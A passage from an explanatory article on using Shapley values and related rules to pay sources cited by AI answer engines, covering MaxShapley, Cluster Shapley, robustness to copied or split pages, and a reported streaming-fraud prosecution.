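| Leave-one-out, rescaled | 8.2¢ | 0¢ | 21.8¢ |
| Shapley value | 10.6¢ | 5.3¢ | 14.1¢ |

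Retrieved documents often overlap. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 questions from a benchmark that supplies 15 retrieved passages or images with each question. In 28% of cases, a passage or image outside the benchmark's official evidence was enough to establish a needed fact. The paper also used software to hide evidence from four models in long documents that repeat the same fact. Across the models, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the official evidence was hidden but not when every copy was. Leave-one-out scoring would have treated the official evidence as unnecessary in those cases. Each model had only 25 to 32 answers, but the gap was large for all four. Hiding copies also can't reveal which one the model read, so even a perfect test of this kind gives no reason to prefer one copy to another, and the Shapley value splits the credit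 between them.

Leave-one-out remains popular because it takes little computation. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which scores passages to discard the useless ones, found it a reasonable choice when computation is limited, but less accurate and robust than Shapley scoring. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score at once. *Jevidence* (2026) trains a method to predict such scores from a model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of the text affects the next step. These methods can help explain a model's output, but payments based on even a fast and accurate estimate of the leave-one-out score would still give B nothing.

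### How MaxShapley divides an answer

MaxShapley, the method of Patel and colleagues, avoids the 2ᵐ evaluations by using a value *U* that can be computed without generating new answers. The method starts from the answer the user saw and has four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into key points, and a further prompt removes repeats. The *Kiss and Tell* answer has two: Temple played the part, and Temple served as Chief of Protocol.
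2. The model scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The prompt defines 0.3 as minimal support, 0.7 as substantial and 1 as complete, and it rules out credit for merely covering the same topic. With *n* points and *m* sources this takes *n* × *m* scores, though the operator can request several in one call.
3. The value of a group is its best support for each point, multiplied by the weight of the point and added up: *U*(*I*) = Σ *w*ⱼ × max *v*ᵢⱼ. Here *v*ᵢⱼ is source *i*'s support for point *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the point's weight. This is the value used for Example 2 above, with both weights equal to ½.
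4. Ordinary arithmetic turns the scores into Shapley values.

The last step uses additivity to treat each point as a separate game. In Example 2, A's support for point 1 is 0.9 and B's is 0.6. Either source alone would provide the first 0.6, so whichever arrives first earns it. Each arrives first half the time, so each gets 0.3. Only A provides the remaining 0.3, so A gets all of it. A's share of point 1 is therefore 0.6 and B's is 0.3. The point has a weight of ½, so A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.15. C is the only source supporting point 2 and gets half of 0.8, or 0.40.

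The same reasoning works for any number of sources: those that reach a stretch share it equally. If the scores for one point, sorted from lowest to highest, are *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and *v*₀ = 0, the source in position *r* receives

φᵣ = (*v*₁ − *v*₀) ÷ *m* + (*v*₂ − *v*₁) ÷ (*m* − 1) + … + (*v*ᵣ − *v*ᵣ₋₁) ÷ (*m* − *r* + 1)

The computation only requires sorting the scores and going through them once. The results are exact Shapley values for this *U*, but *U* is a substitute for the quality of the answers the engine would have written. MaxShapley never reruns the engine without a source. It measures whether a source supports what the answer says, so, like a citation, it can credit a page for a point the model wrote from memory.

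The weights also affect how much each source is paid. If the operator gave the weed killer's timing 80% of the weight in the lawn answer and mowing height 20%, C's share of the payment would fall from 47% to 18%. Patel and colleagues weighted all points equally in their tests to avoid relying on a model's judgement for one more number.

Under their rule, B's agreement adds no value once A has fully supported a point. Patel and colleagues describe a variant in which each additional source that reaches a stretch raises the stretch's value by a fraction λ. With λ = ½, the stretch that A and B both reach in Example 2 is worth 50% more, which raises B's score from 0.15 to 0.225 and A's from 0.30 to 0.375. Readers may well want a disputed claim confirmed, but Patel and colleagues warn that the second source may be a copy of the first.

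### Agreement with human labels and exact calculation

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on three collections of questions. Questions in HotPotQA and MuSiQUE require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, while MS MARCO is a less tidy collection of passages for searches. Some of the original labels were wrong, so two people relabelled 100 questions from HotPotQA, 100 from MuSiQUE and 95 from MS MARCO. Each question came with six sources, and they decided together which were relevant.

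One test compared the relevant sources with the same number of sources at the top of MaxShapley's ranking. It measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On MuSiQUE, MaxShapley scored 0.88 with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. If every question had two relevant sources and the method always found at least one, that score would mean it found both for 82% of questions.

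MaxShapley reached this score with 5.4% as many tokens as the exact calculation. Tokens are the units of text that models process and operators pay for. KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, evaluates a sample of groups and fits a simple linear formula to the results. It needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement. Leave-one-out scored only 0.52 on HotPotQA. Removing one sentence at a time, rather than one source, lowered its score to 0.26 and used more than three times as many tokens.

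A second test compared MaxShapley's ranking of the sources with the ranking from an exact Shapley calculation that graded newly written answers. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, MaxShapley scored above 0.5 on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE. Agreement was moderate on MS MARCO, where every Shapley method did worse. Patel and colleagues note that some of its sources confuse even human readers. This matters for payment because open-web pages resemble MS MARCO's passages more than clean Wikipedia articles. Questions that combine more facts were harder too. On all 2,417 answerable MuSiQUE questions, some of which need three to five steps, average agreement with the labels was lower, though still above 0.70.

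Neither test checks whether sources would receive the right amounts. A method that split the payment for an answer 90 to 10 between two sources would score perfectly on both tests even if the correct split was 51 to 49. The tests show that MaxShapley is good at finding the right sources and fairly good at ranking them, but not that it divides money correctly.

### Judges that react to wording

On HotPotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels more closely than the exact calculation did. This is surprising because the exact calculation was meant to be the standard, and its grader was given the correct answer when one was available. Patel and colleagues attribute the result to the language model that grades the answers.

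They give an example about the writer Connie May Fowler. Two answers said that Fowler was a memoirist and named the same two memoirs, with slightly different wording. The grader gave one answer 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. The engine had written the 0.3 answer from four relevant sources, and the 1.0 answer from the same four plus an irrelevant one. In any order where the irrelevant source arrives just after the other four, it would be credited with 0.7 for contributing nothing. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because adding the source did raise the grade.

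Errors like this give small credits to irrelevant sources. To keep these credits from distorting the comparisons, Patel and colleagues set every share below 0.05 to zero for all methods except MaxShapley. An operator who paid sources by such scores would need a similar cut-off, which would also deny payment for some small but genuine contributions.

A common remedy is to grade each answer several times and average the grades. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, attribute about 47% of the random variation in their results to grading and 53% to writing the summaries, and they average four grades per summary. Averaging helps when a grader gives the same text different scores. It would not have helped with the Fowler answers, because the grader gave each text the same score every time. The operator would have to write several versions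 of each answer and grade them all, which would make an already large computation several times larger.

MaxShapley asks the model for smaller judgements and makes each of them only once, but the result still depends on the order of the sources and the choice of prompts. On 30 MuSiQUE questions, agreement with the labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random, so Patel and colleagues shuffle the sources before every call. On 30-question samples, dropping the prompt that removes repeated key points raised agreement from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQUE and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO. In a payment scheme, changing that prompt would shift money between producers.

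The main tests used GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models now more than a year old. Today's best models are probably more consistent judges, but an operator scoring millions of answers will be tempted to use a cheap one.

### Grouping similar documents

Ye and Yoganarasimhan treat *U* as a black box, so the operator can use any measure of quality, including readers' ratings or the time they spend on a summary. To test the approach on Amazon reviews, they wrote two questions about each of 24 products, retrieved the eight most relevant reviews, and had GPT-4o summarise them and grade each summary from 0 to 10 on how much useful information it covered.

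One question was about the quality of a wireless game controller. A review that compared it with a faulty product bought elsewhere had a Shapley value of 1.83, while one that mostly praised the fast delivery got 0.17. The eight reviews' values add up to 9.00, so an equal split would have given each review 1.125, more than six times the delivery review's value.

Computing these exact values took 255 summaries, one for each non-empty group of reviews, and cost about $1.30 per question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculate that this would cost Perplexity $520 million a month at its 2025 volume of about 400 million queries a month. Using a small open model would cut this to $8.3 million a month, or about $100 million a year, as much as Perplexity's annualised revenue in March 2025.

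Their method, Cluster Shapley, reduces the number of summaries needed by grouping documents with similar content. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and documents whose numbers are close enough form a group. The method computes exact Shapley values for the groups and splits each group's value equally among its members. For the controller question, grouping eight reviews into six groups reduced the number of summaries from 255 to 63.

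The number of evaluations saved depends on how much error the operator will accept. With very broad groups, Cluster Shapley needed 2% of the evaluations and missed the exact values by an average of 26%. With narrower groups the error fell to 12%, but the method needed 60% of the evaluations, so an operator that wants accurate payments would save less than half of them. When few evaluations were allowed, Cluster Shapley still had about half the error of KernelSHAP and random sampling.

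Ye and Yoganarasimhan also tested two rules that need almost no computation. An equal split had an average error of 158%, and a split by how closely each review matched the question had an error of 32%. In absolute terms, the two rules were about equally wrong, by 0.33 and 0.34 points per review when the average review was worth 1.08. The equal split has a much larger percentage error because it greatly overpays reviews that are worth almost nothing, like the one about delivery. Spammers would supply sources of this kind, so the percentage error is relevant to payment, but for a typical review both rules are off by about 30%.

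### From scores to money

Ye and Yoganarasimhan give two formulas for turning scores into revenue shares. In both, β is the fraction of revenue that goes to sources, such as the half that Gist shares or the 80% in Example 1. When one question brings in revenue *r* of its own, for instance from an advertisement, source *i* receives

β × *r* × φᵢ ÷ (sum of φ over that question's sources)

When subscriptions bring in a total *R* for the month, source *i* receives

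β × *R* × (average φᵢ over all questions) ÷ (sum of those averages over all sources)

The formulas can give very different results. Suppose there are 60 cents to pay for the lawn answer and one other answer, whose only source, D, supports it poorly and scores 0.15. If each answer has its own 30 cents, D gets all 30 and A gets 10.6. If the 60 cents is a common pool, D gets 9 cents and A gets 18. The pooled formula pays more for good answers. The per-answer formula pays out the full amount however bad the answer is, so a poor source earns well wherever it has no competition.

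Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest scoring only a random sample of questions to save computing. A 1% sample would cut the cost of exact scoring from $1.30 to 1.3 cents per question, and payments would still be right on average. But a page that helped with 100 answers in a month would have a 37% chance of being missed by the sample and earning nothing. Sampling therefore makes small producers' incomes even less predictable than citation counts do.

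### The choice of game

The axioms determine the shares once the operator has chosen *U*. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a news marketplace that breaks articles into facts and comments, records which publishers carried each one, and pays those publishers when an answer uses it. The paper proves that three quite different payment rules are all Shapley values, each for a different game, which shows how much depends on the choice of *U*.

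Example 2 shows the difference, assuming each source either contains a point or doesn't. Sources A and B contain point 1, and only C contains point 2.

| What a group of sources is worth | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of points that the group can supply | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Everything if the group can supply all the points, otherwise nothing | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| The share of points that a member of the group published first (here A and C) | 50% | 0% | 50% |

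The shares in all three rows satisfy the four axioms, and B's share ranges from zero to a quarter. In the middle row, C earns two thirds because it is the only source that every group needs.

Mobius and colleagues applied the three rules to 1,974 real search queries about the war between the United States and Iran, from one hour in June 2026. Established outlets with large reporting staffs received 42% of the money under the equal split, 46–50% when the first publisher took all, and 50% under the all-or-nothing rule. Although the last two totals are close, switching between those two rules would move about a third of the money from some publishers to others.

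Shapley payments also depend on which sources count as players. When Mobius and colleagues looked only at the articles retrieved for each query, 86% of the facts and comments in the answers seemed to come from a single publisher, and all three rules gave almost the same result. When they looked at every article in their collection, the average item had 22 publishers and only 27% had just one. Their evidence comes from one heavily covered event, so overlap is probably lower for most topics. But a method that considers only the retrieved sources, as MaxShapley does, can't distinguish the only source of a fact from the only one the search retrieved. In Example 2, if the engine had not retrieved A, B's score would have doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 with no change to B's page.

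### Fair shares and honest producers

The four axioms concern how to divide credit within one game. They don't prevent a producer from gaining by changing the game, for instance by editing a page, adding another or withdrawing one, so they don't guarantee incentive compatibility.

Suppose that in Example 2, B's publisher rewrites its page to phrase the advice the way answer engines tend to, without adding any information. The scoring model then raises B's support for point 1 from 0.6 to 0.9, and A and B now get 0.225 each. B's score has risen by half and A's has fallen by a quarter, but the answer is still worth 0.85 and the reader sees no improvement. All four axioms hold before and after the rewrite.

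Ye and Yoganarasimhan make a reasonable case that Shapley payments still give producers good incentives. The only source that can answer a rare question gets the full value of the answer, while a source that repeats what others have said gets little. Publishers would therefore have a reason to find something new, although the formula doesn't account for the cost of finding it.

They are less persuasive when they argue that gaming would be difficult in practice. In their view, producers can't directly influence the valuation, because the operator controls the summaries and the grading and keeps its retrieval methods secret. But producers write the text that goes into all of these steps. A producer who receives regular payments can edit some pages, leave others alone, and see which earn more.

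Patel and colleagues present MaxShapley as a step towards incentive-compatible search and leave its resistance to deliberate manipulation for future work. Mobius and colleagues do not model how publishers would respond to their rules. Researchers have proved more about data used to train models. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that some attribution scores reward the AI company for further training that lowers authors' pay. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that no rule can both pay every submitted name its exact Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by submitting under several names. The proof needs only two contributors, one of whom pretends to be two, and doesn't depend on anything specific to training.

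## Copied, paraphrased and split sources

Shapley payment can reward a producer for publishing the same thing twice. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) gives a simple example from a market where companies sell data for training models. Two sellers offer identical data, so each gets half the money. If one lists a second copy under another name, each of the three listings gets a third. The copier then collects 2/3 and the honest seller 1/3, although the buyer's model is no better.

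The same thing happens in Example 2. Suppose B's owner puts its page on a second site and the engine retrieves both. Three pages now support point 1 up to 0.6, and they split the credit for that part equally. Only A supports the rest, from 0.6 to 0.9. Since the point has a weight of ½, B's owner gets 0.20 instead of 0.15, and A gets 0.25 instead of 0.30. C still gets 0.40 because the copy doesn't cover the second point. B's owner gains because pages arrive in random order and earn only what they add, so the owner is paid only if one of its pages arrives before A. That happens half the time with one page and two-thirds of the time with two.

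With *k* pages, B's owner gets 0.30 × *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). The first copy adds 0.05 and the next 0.025. As copies increase, B's total approaches 0.30 and A's falls towards 0.15, so the two sources nearly swap incomes. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. In games with diminishing returns, where a player adds less to a larger group, copying never lowers a player's total Shapley payment, which climbs towards the value the player would have alone. One of their examples concerns where to build facilities such as hospitals when each customer uses the best one available. Its value formula is the same as MaxShapley's, with customers in place of key points, so their theorem also covers MaxShapley.

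At 30 cents per answer, B's first copy earns 1.8 cents, or about $18 over 1,000 answers. A can copy its page too, and if both owners post the same number of pages, each earns what it did before the copying. They are competing for the 10.6 cents per answer that the shared stretch brings in. If every page costs the same to keep online, each owner does best by spending about a quarter of that amount, so together they spend about half of it on duplicates.

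Copying pays better when more producers carry the same fact. In Mobius and colleagues' news data, an average of 22 publishers carried each item. If all 22 shared the payment equally, one extra page would raise a publisher's share from 4.5% to 8.7%.

Some rules that take less computation are even easier to exploit. If the operator pays equally per citation, copying B raises its owner's income from 10 to 15 cents and cuts A's and C's to 7.5 cents each. Cluster Shapley splits a group's value equally, so if A and B form one group, each gets 0.225, and a single copy of B raises its owner's share to 0.30 and cuts A's to 0.15. A copy can also displace another source from the retrieval list. If the engine fetches only three pages and the copy displaces A, B's owner gets 0.30 at once and the answer's value falls from 0.85 to 0.70.

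### Penalising similar pages

Agarwal and colleagues repair the Shapley value by cutting the pay of listings that resemble others:

payment to *i* = φᵢ × exp(−λ × Σ *s*ᵢⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between listings *i* and *j*, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only if they are identical. The sum covers every other listing, and λ sets how harsh the penalty is. With λ = ln 2, about 0.69, each additional identical listing halves a seller's payment per listing. A seller with *n* identical listings then gets at most *n* ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹ times the original payment, which is never an increase. Agarwal and colleagues therefore prove that copying can't raise a seller's total payment, apart from a small error from estimating Shapley values by sampling.

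The penalty also reduces the pay of sellers who never copied. In the market with two identical sellers, with λ = 1, each receives 18% of the money before anyone copies, and 63% stays unspent. If one seller then posts a copy, that seller's total falls to 9%. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, criticise the method for cutting honest sellers' pay.

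Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if sellers are anonymous, as Agarwal and colleagues show by comparing two markets. In one, two sellers have the same data, and one of them lists it twice. In the other, three honest sellers each list the same data once. The operator sees three identical listings in both markets. If it has to pay out all the money and treat identical listings equally, each listing gets a third, and the copier collects two thirds. So an operator that wants to spend the whole budget without rewarding copies needs a reason to treat identical listings differently, such as knowing who owns them or which came first.

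They also give an exact condition for a penalty to make copying unprofitable. If *f*(*x*) is the fraction of pay a listing keeps when its total similarity to the others is *x*, copying is never profitable only if (*c* + 1) × *f*(*x* + *c*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every number of copies *c*. For a single copy, the fraction must at least halve when an identical listing appears. Two honest producers with identical pages would therefore together earn at most half of what one would have earned alone.

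Outlets lose almost all of their payment when a fact is widely reported. If 22 outlets carry a fact and each pair of articles has a similarity of 0.5, every outlet keeps 2⁻¹⁰·⁵ of its share, less than a thousandth, even with the smallest λ that works. The operator could scale the payments back up until the budget is spent, but in the two-seller market this brings the copier's share back to exactly 2/3.

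Paraphrasing also weakens the protection. If *n* producers carry the same fact and one of them posts a rewritten second page, that page is profitable under the same penalty when its similarity to the original is below log₂(2*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)). For two producers the threshold is 0.42, so the rewrite has to be quite different. For 22 producers it is 0.94, and light editing may be enough. A larger λ lowers the threshold but reduces honest producers' payments further.

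### Changing the weights

Han and colleagues avoid measuring similarity and instead change how much each group of players counts. The Shapley value averages a source's contribution over arrival orders. The Banzhaf value, which researchers mostly use to measure voting power, averages over groups:

βᵢ = (1 ÷ 2ᵐ⁻¹) × Σ [ *U*(*I* with *i* added) − *U*(*I*) ]

The sum runs over all groups *I* of the other *m* − 1 sources. Posting *k* extra copies multiplies an owner's total Banzhaf payment by (*k* + 1) ÷ 2ᵏ. One copy leaves the total unchanged, two cut it by a quarter, and with many copies it falls towards zero.

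Han and colleagues test any rule of this family by the weight it puts on groups of each size. A source adds the most to small groups, so copying is profitable if it shifts weight towards them. With three players, the Shapley value puts equal weight (1/3 each) on joining an empty group, joining one other player and joining two. After one player posts a copy, those weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for that player. They prove that a rule withstands copying in every such game exactly when no number of copies can raise the total weight on groups up to any given size.

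They use this condition to design what they call the robust Shapley value. It keeps the usual weights for larger groups but lowers the weight of any group of size *s* smaller than ⌊(*m* − 1) ÷ 2⌋, multiplying it by

⌈(*m* − 1) ÷ 2⌉! × ⌊(*m* − 1) ÷ 2⌋! ÷ ( *s*! × (*m* − *s* − 1)! )

The half-brackets round up and down. In Example 2 this halves the weight of arriving first, from 1/3 to 1/6.

The table shows each rule applied to Example 2, before and after B's owner posts one exact copy. The similarity penalty results assume λ = ln 2, a similarity of 0.5 between A and B, and none between C and the others.

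| Rule | A | B's owner | C | Total paid, out of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.300 → 0.250 | 0.150 → 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.850 → 0.850 |
| Similarity penalty | 0.212 → 0.125 | 0.106 → 0.071 | 0.400 | 0.718 → 0.596 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.300 → 0.225 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.850 → 0.775 |
| Robust Shapley value | 0.225 → 0.175 | 0.100 → 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.658 → 0.608 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0 → 0 | 0.400 | 0.550 → 0.550 |

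The three repairs stop B's owner from gaining, but A still loses money whenever B posts a copy. Under the similarity penalty, A loses a larger fraction of its pay than the copier does. Han and colleagues, like Agarwal and colleagues, call a rule robust if the copier doesn't gain, and that definition doesn't protect the copier's rivals. A publisher could still post a copy to hurt a competitor, at no cost under the Banzhaf value. The robust Shapley value also cuts C's pay by a sixth, although no other page covers C's point.

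Leave-one-out protects A but pays B nothing to begin with, and it is very easy to sabotage. Anyone could cut C's payment from 0.40 to zero by posting a copy of C's page, because removing either page alone would then leave the answer just as good.

Scaling the payments up to spend the whole budget causes a problem here too. If the operator does this with the Banzhaf value, the payment to B's owner rises from 0.150 to 0.165, so copying is profitable again. Without scaling, the Banzhaf payments to 22 outlets carrying the same fact would total about a hundred-thousandth of the fact's value.

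Rewording a copy doesn't help much, which is an advantage over the similarity penalty. Han and colleagues prove that slightly altering *k* + 1 copies earns at most (*k* + 1) × ε more than exact copies would, where ε is the most that an altered copy adds once another copy is present. A paraphrase with no new information should have an ε near zero, however different its wording. But in an answer engine, ε also depends on the language model that scores the sources, and Patel and colleagues found that rewording an answer could move its grade from 0.3 to 1.0. If the scoring model is that sensitive to wording, a paraphrase could appear to add a lot.

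Han and colleagues also tested the rules by training models on three standard datasets, one of forest types and two of images. Three to five honest players held data, and another player entered its data under more and more names. That player's share of the payments grew under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf or robust Shapley value. Leave-one-out gave erratic results, because it depends on a single comparison between two trained models and training is partly random. A language model's grades are noisy too, so leave-one-out would probably also be erratic for AI-generated answers.

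### Charging for every copy

Ohrimenko and colleagues make the copier pay to enter. In their market, every party both supplies data and buys the finished model, as when several hospitals train a cancer detector together. Each party pays for the improvement over the model it could have trained alone, and the market divides the money by Shapley value. A party that enters under five names pays five times. The value of a group *S* is

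*v*(*S*) = *G*(*S*) + Σ [ *G*(*S*) − *G*(*j*) ]

where *G* is the accuracy of a model trained on a group's data and the sum runs over every member *j* of *S*.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits. An honest party had 0s and 8s, a second party had 2s and 8s, and the model had to recognise all three digits. The second party created four replicas of itself with the same images. When the researchers based the Shapley value on accuracy alone, the second party's combined share rose with each replica and the honest party's share fell. With the new value function, the two shares stayed equal.

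The copier loses money, as an example with rounded numbers shows. Suppose each party alone can recognise two-thirds of the test images and the two together can recognise all of them. Each gains 1/3 from the pooled model, pays 1/3 and gets back half of the 2/3 collected, so both break even on the payments. If the copier enters twice, it pays 2/3 and the market collects 1. The copier still gets back half, so it ends up 1/6 worse off and the honest party 1/6 better off.

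The experiment is better evidence for the method than the theorem is. The proof assumes that data adds more value as other parties join, whereas Han and colleagues' games have diminishing returns. Under the proof's assumption, their formula for the effect of one copy implies that copying wouldn't raise a party's total payment under the ordinary Shapley value either. The digit data don't meet this assumption, since each party adds 2/3 alone and only 1/3 after the other, but the method still worked.

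The market balances its budget and resists copying, a combination that Agarwal and colleagues rule out for anonymous sellers. It can do both because the sellers supply the money. An answer engine's sources have no similar reason to pay, since the gardener who wrote page B isn't buying a better lawn answer. The operator could charge each site a fee, but to stop the copy in Example 2, the fee would have to exceed the $18 that the copy earns over 1,000 answers. An honest site that contributed as much per answer as B, but to only 100 answers, would earn about $5, so the fee would drive it out.

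### Splitting and withholding

Copying a source doesn't always raise its owner's payment under the Shapley value. In the question about Corliss Archer, the source that names the actress and the source that gives her government post each get half. If the owner of the page about the post adds a copy of it, that owner's total share falls to a third, because the answer needs only one of the two copies but still needs the page about the actress.

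*On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) analyzes the same game with people who supply arguments for a recommendation. Someone who holds two interchangeable arguments gets a third of the value by declaring both but half by hiding one. A producer with two interchangeable pages would likewise earn more by taking one down.

A publisher can also raise its share by splitting a page. Suppose an answer is worthless unless it contains all three of the facts it needs. If one page supplies two facts and another page supplies the third, each page gets half. If the first publisher puts its two facts on separate pages, each of the three pages gets a third, so that publisher's share rises to two thirds. Splitting would gain nothing under MaxShapley, which values each key point separately, and copying would gain nothing in the three-fact example. An operator's choice of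 value function therefore affects which trick producers use. Both tricks hurt readers, who have to wade through duplicates or open two pages to read one article.

Game theorists studied this problem long before answer engines existed. In *Coalitional games in open anonymous environments*, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005) looked for ways to divide money that remain stable when people can hide abilities or use several names. They adapted the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving, and showed that a relaxed version always exists. In *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008) adapted the Shapley value to the same setting. In the recommendation game, their rule removes the gain from hiding an argument.

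The operator needs more information for such rules. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) points out that the values of groups of players aren't enough to work out what a false name would earn. The operator must also know what each player brings, which for an answer means which page contains which fact. MaxShapley's support scores provide roughly that. However, Han and colleagues note that Ohta and colleagues assume every skill is unique. Two pages with the same fact violate that assumption, so the rule handles splitting but not copying.

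Burnat and Davidson note that volume-based valuation, which pays for how much variety a dataset adds, is immune to exact copies but not to splitting or paraphrasing. They also describe research showing that contributors can exaggerate their data's value under the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out rules without using more than one name.

### Copying, rewriting and confirming

Suppose a new page in Example 2 supports point 1 at 0.6 and reads much like B. B's publisher may have posted it, another site may have asked a language model to rewrite B, or a second gardener may have tested the weed killer independently and reached the same result. In all three cases, MaxShapley gives the new page 0.10 and cuts B to 0.10 and A to 0.25. A similarity penalty also treats the three cases alike, because it depends only on how similar the texts are.

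These cases should be paid very differently. B's publisher should earn nothing extra for a second copy. A site that only rewrites B should earn little, and B should keep its income. The second gardener should get a full share and perhaps a bonus, because the advice is now more reliable.

The variant of MaxShapley that rewards agreement pays such a bonus. When *t* sources reach a stretch, Patel and colleagues multiply its value by

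*g*(*t*) = 1 + λ × (*t* − 1) for *t* ≥ 1

Here λ is the size of the bonus, not the similarity penalty of Agarwal and colleagues. At λ = 0 the rule is ordinary MaxShapley, and at λ = 1 every source earns what it would earn alone. The sources that reach a stretch still share its value equally, so the payments remain exact Shapley values and take no more computation.

The bonus makes copying far more profitable. With λ = ½, B starts at 0.225. If its owner posts a copy, three sources reach the shared stretch, and its value rises from 0.45 to 0.60. The owner gets two-thirds of that, or 0.40, which is a gain of 0.175, compared with 0.05 without the bonus. Each further copy would increase the gain, without limit. If the operator has a fixed 30 cents to pay for the answer, C's payment also falls, from 12 to 10.4 cents, although nobody copied its page.

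Patel and colleagues suggest capping the bonus, removing duplicates first or grouping similar sources. A cap of 1.5 would limit B's owner to 0.30 after the copy, still a larger gain than with no bonus. Removing duplicates helps against exact copies and syndicated articles. For rewritten pages, the operator has to choose a similarity threshold. One low enough to catch paraphrases will also catch separate reports of the same event, because an agency's figures, a court ruling or a football score leave little room for original wording.

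No setting of a similarity penalty resolves this conflict. To make copying unprofitable, the penalty has to leave two identical pages with at most half each of what one would earn alone, but to reward confirmation at λ = ½, the operator has to pay two pages together one and a half times as much as one. The operator therefore needs evidence about where the pages came from.

### Dates and owners

One kind of evidence is the date of publication. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) tests a version of the Shapley value that adds groups of data in the order they were produced. Later groups that merely duplicated the original data got nothing, and the original kept its full payment. The ordinary Shapley value gave the duplicates part of the original's payment. It also gave almost nothing to a group that had usefully transformed the data, and credited most of the improvement to the raw data.

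In Example 2, this rule pays any later copy of B nothing and still distributes the full 0.85. Agarwal and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply, because the rule treats identical pages differently according to their dates. But the split between A and B then depends on which came first. If A came first, A gets 0.45 and B gets nothing, whereas if B came first, B gets 0.30 and A gets 0.15.

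An operator can't trust publishers' own dates when money depends on them, and the date its crawler first saw a page can mislead too. If the crawler visits a large aggregator every few minutes and a small local site once a week, a rewritten story can appear older than the original. Even accurate dates show only which page came first, not whether the later page's author copied the earlier one or confirmed it, and a strict date rule pays the later page nothing in either case.

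Burnat and Davidson discuss a softer version, the priority-aware Shapley value, in which originals and works derived from them can both earn something. They consider it appropriate when reliable records show which works derive from which. Such records plausibly exist for datasets and for articles licensed from a news agency, but a site that uses AI to rewrite a competitor's story has a strong incentive not to keep them. The operator can look for other signs of copying, such as an unusual mistake that appears on both pages, but a careful rewriter can correct mistakes or combine several articles so that no single page is the original.

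Knowing who owns the sources settles different cases. If the operator knows that B and its copy have the same owner, it can treat them as one source with a support of 0.6, and the owner's share returns to 0.15. The second gardener and the site that rewrote B each keep a full share because they have different owners.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) examines the same limits for training data. It aims to prevent what it calls the shell company attack, in which a supplier divides its data among several companies to increase its total payment. Under its method, a group's value doesn't change when the other players regroup. The paper also describes a copier attack, in which one group duplicates another group's valuable data. It proposes detecting and deleting duplicates beforehand as an ad hoc remedy. It calls defending against both attacks at once, for value functions in general, an open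 problem.

Grouping by owner also depends on information that owners would rather withhold. In Example 2, B's publisher loses 0.05 by admitting that it owns the second site, so the operator can't rely on voluntary declarations and has to check identities itself.

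## Fake queries and streaming fraud

Knowing who owns each page would keep a producer from collecting twice for the same fact, but the producer could still send fake queries, which are questions asked only to trigger payment. The rules described so far treat the month's questions as fixed, although anyone with an account can add to them. Music streaming has the same problem with fake plays, and a criminal case in New York has made one scheme's figures public.

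### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected about $8 million in royalties between 2017 and 2024 for plays that no listener chose. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith opened thousands of accounts on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music and used software to play songs he owned on them day and night.

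Smith calculated his expected earnings in an email to himself in October 2017. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, each running 20 streaming accounts, for a total of 1,040. Each streaming account could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes without a break. At half a cent per play, he expected $3,307 a day, $99,216 a month and $1,207,128 a year. That is about $95 a month per streaming account.

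The real rate was probably lower. In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which works out to 0.3 cents per play. An account playing 636 songs a day would still earn about $57 a month at that rate.

Smith kept his costs down by buying email addresses in bulk, paying people abroad to fill in the sign-up forms, and choosing family plans, which cost less per person. A financial company supplied debit cards in dozens of invented names because Smith had said they were the names of his employees. From about 2020 to 2023, he put $1.3 million of his royalties onto those cards.

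Smith also had to avoid notice. He logged in through virtual private networks so the accounts would not all appear to run from his home. Because a single song with a billion plays would look suspicious, he needed many songs with few plays each. An AI music company agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. Smith gave them randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and credited them to artists such as "Calorie Event".

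By June 2019 the scheme was earning about $110,000 a month. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million fake plays in one month of 2023. If Smith was running 10,000 accounts that month, his peak number, each played about 270 songs a day, less than half the 2017 rate.

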